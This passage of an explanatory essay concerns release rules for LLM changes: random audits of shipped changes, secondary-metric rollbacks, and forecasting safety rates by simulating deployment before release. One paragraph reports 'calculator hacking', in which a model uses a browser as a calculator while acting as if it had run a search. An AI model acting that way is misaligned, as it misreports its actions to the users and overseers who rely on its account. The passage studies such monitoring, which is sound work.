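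The remedy is to audit some shipped changes, chosen at random, by running A/B tests on them anyway. In the support-agent example, the rule predicts that shipped changes raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, so a much lower average in the audits is a warning. The audits can run after the release starts if a small share of users stays on the old version.

Schultzberg simulated a case in which large evaluation gains stopped helping users partway through. Without audits, 31% of shipped changes then failed to help, against a target of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of shipped changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of launches, and reduced the number of harmful launches from 59 to 23 per run. But auditing 40% of changes takes a lot of resources, and the paper doesn't establish what rate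 would be best.

An audit also needs to check more than one outcome. *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that Spotify teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or user retention, might get worse. A rule that limits the risk of harming one outcome does not protect the others. Spotify recommends using evaluations to choose what to test, not to replace the tests.

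### Rare catastrophic harms

The method can extend to safety when the harm is common enough to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those after release. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with only 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also deliberately difficult, so their scores may poorly predict how often harm will occur.

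Even for common misbehaviour, the forecasts were unreliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were also much too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

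A developer cannot learn a release rule from past launches for a catastrophic harm that has never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Every recorded outcome is zero, so the developer cannot estimate how the harm varies with the evaluation score. Simulated conversations don't solve this, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but they note that this would still miss harms that depend on abilities the old conversations never call for.

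Schultzberg's fallback options do not suit such harms either. An A/B test exposes real users to the change, so a developer who is unsure whether a model could cause a catastrophe would have to withhold or restrict it instead. Audits would detect the danger only after release. The 10% target is also unsuitable, because it limits only how often a change fails to help, so a slight fall in the resolution rate counts the same as a disaster. The check for judge bias still applies, because it needs only human labels on both models' answers.
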